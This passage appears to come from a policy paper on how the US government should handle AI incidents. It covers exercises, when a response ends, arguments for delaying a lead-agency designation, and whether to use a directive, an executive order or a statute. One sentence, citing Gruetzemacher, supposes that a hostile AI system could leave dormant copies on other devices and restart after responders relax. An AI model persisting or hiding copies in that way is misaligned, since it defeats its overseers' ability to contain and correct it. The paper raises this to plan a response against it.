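Exercises should include developers, hospitals and at least one case in which the cause changes halfway through. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses an incident-response checklist that includes an emergency plan, arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and reviews after incidents. CISA's 2024 exercises would count towards the third item, but they centred on cybersecurity. A first exercise within 90 days of the designation, then one every year, seems reasonable.

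The plan also has to define when an incident ends. Restoring the hospitals' systems is not enough because, as Gruetzemacher warns, a hostile AI system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when responders relax. The lead should therefore close the response only after independent specialists have checked the developer's containment, and a review should follow by a fixed date.

### The case for waiting

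There is a reasonable case for waiting until February 2027 to name a lead for AI incidents, because the incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage and the SIF has until then to settle how the government handles AI.

Naming a lead agency could make the wrong choice hard to reverse. If the White House had chosen in the spring of 2026, it might well have picked Treasury, whose influence owed a lot to one secretary's personal interest. Designations can also become outdated. PPD-41 still requires ODNI to work through a centre that ODNI has broken up. An expiry date of about two years would reduce this risk, and a president could amend a directive sooner. The risk is greater with a statute, which is harder to change.

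The threat is also changing quickly. CNAS (2025) argued that uncertainty about dangerous AI scenarios calls for a nimble approach that emphasises policymakers' awareness and a speedy response. Agencies are unlikely to respond quickly if they first have to work out who is responsible, even though the uncertainty could be a reason to avoid detailed plans. Somebody will have to take reports, preserve logs and help victims whatever the next model can do. Thresholds and technical measures will go out of date faster than these duties, so they belong in an annex that officials revise every year. If damaging incidents become persistent, as Jackson warns, the threat may never be stable enough to justify waiting to plan.

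The best argument for waiting is that a president can appoint someone in a day. Carter chose Denton on the third day of the accident, and the choice worked fairly well. But presidents often take longer to decide that they need somebody. Obama chose Klain 17 days after the first diagnosis in Dallas, when both nurses were already ill, and the Coast Guard took nine days to declare the Gulf spill nationally significant. Denton also came from the agency that licensed the plant, so he brought expertise and legal authority. No federal official could bring both to an AI developer today.

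Setting up a telephone line that hospitals know and having staff practise with the developers would take months, while a president could find a good spokesman overnight. Waiting until February to choose the overall lead may therefore do little harm, but there is no good reason to delay the contact point or the first exercise.

### Directive, order or statute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his executive order on AI, on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make AI companies report on their training activities, safety test results and model weights, according to Lawfare. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

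The revocation ended the reporting requirement but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could have used the Act again. However, even a statute may be temporary, and Congress has repeatedly had to renew this one. The latest extension that Lawfare mentions ran only through September 2026.

PPD-41 has no more legal protection than Biden's order had, yet it has apparently survived three changes of party in the White House, most likely because it mainly tells agencies how to divide their work. Biden's order put duties on companies and became a campaign issue. A directive that only named lead agencies for AI incidents might last as PPD-41 has, but one that also required developers to report would be more likely to be revoked.

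A president who chose a directive would have to publish it, because developers and hospitals would need to read it. Neither a directive nor an executive order could replace state reporting rules. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that a president generally cannot override state laws by executive order, so a developer would still have to file its report with California.

Only a statute could give an AI coordinator anything like the Coast Guard's power over an oil company. That power has lasted under several presidents with different oil policies since Congress strengthened the law after the Exxon Valdez spill. The White House could therefore publish a directive now that sets the roles, the contact point and the exercises, and ask Congress for a narrower law on who may stop an AI agent or examine its logs, and how soon a court must review the decision.
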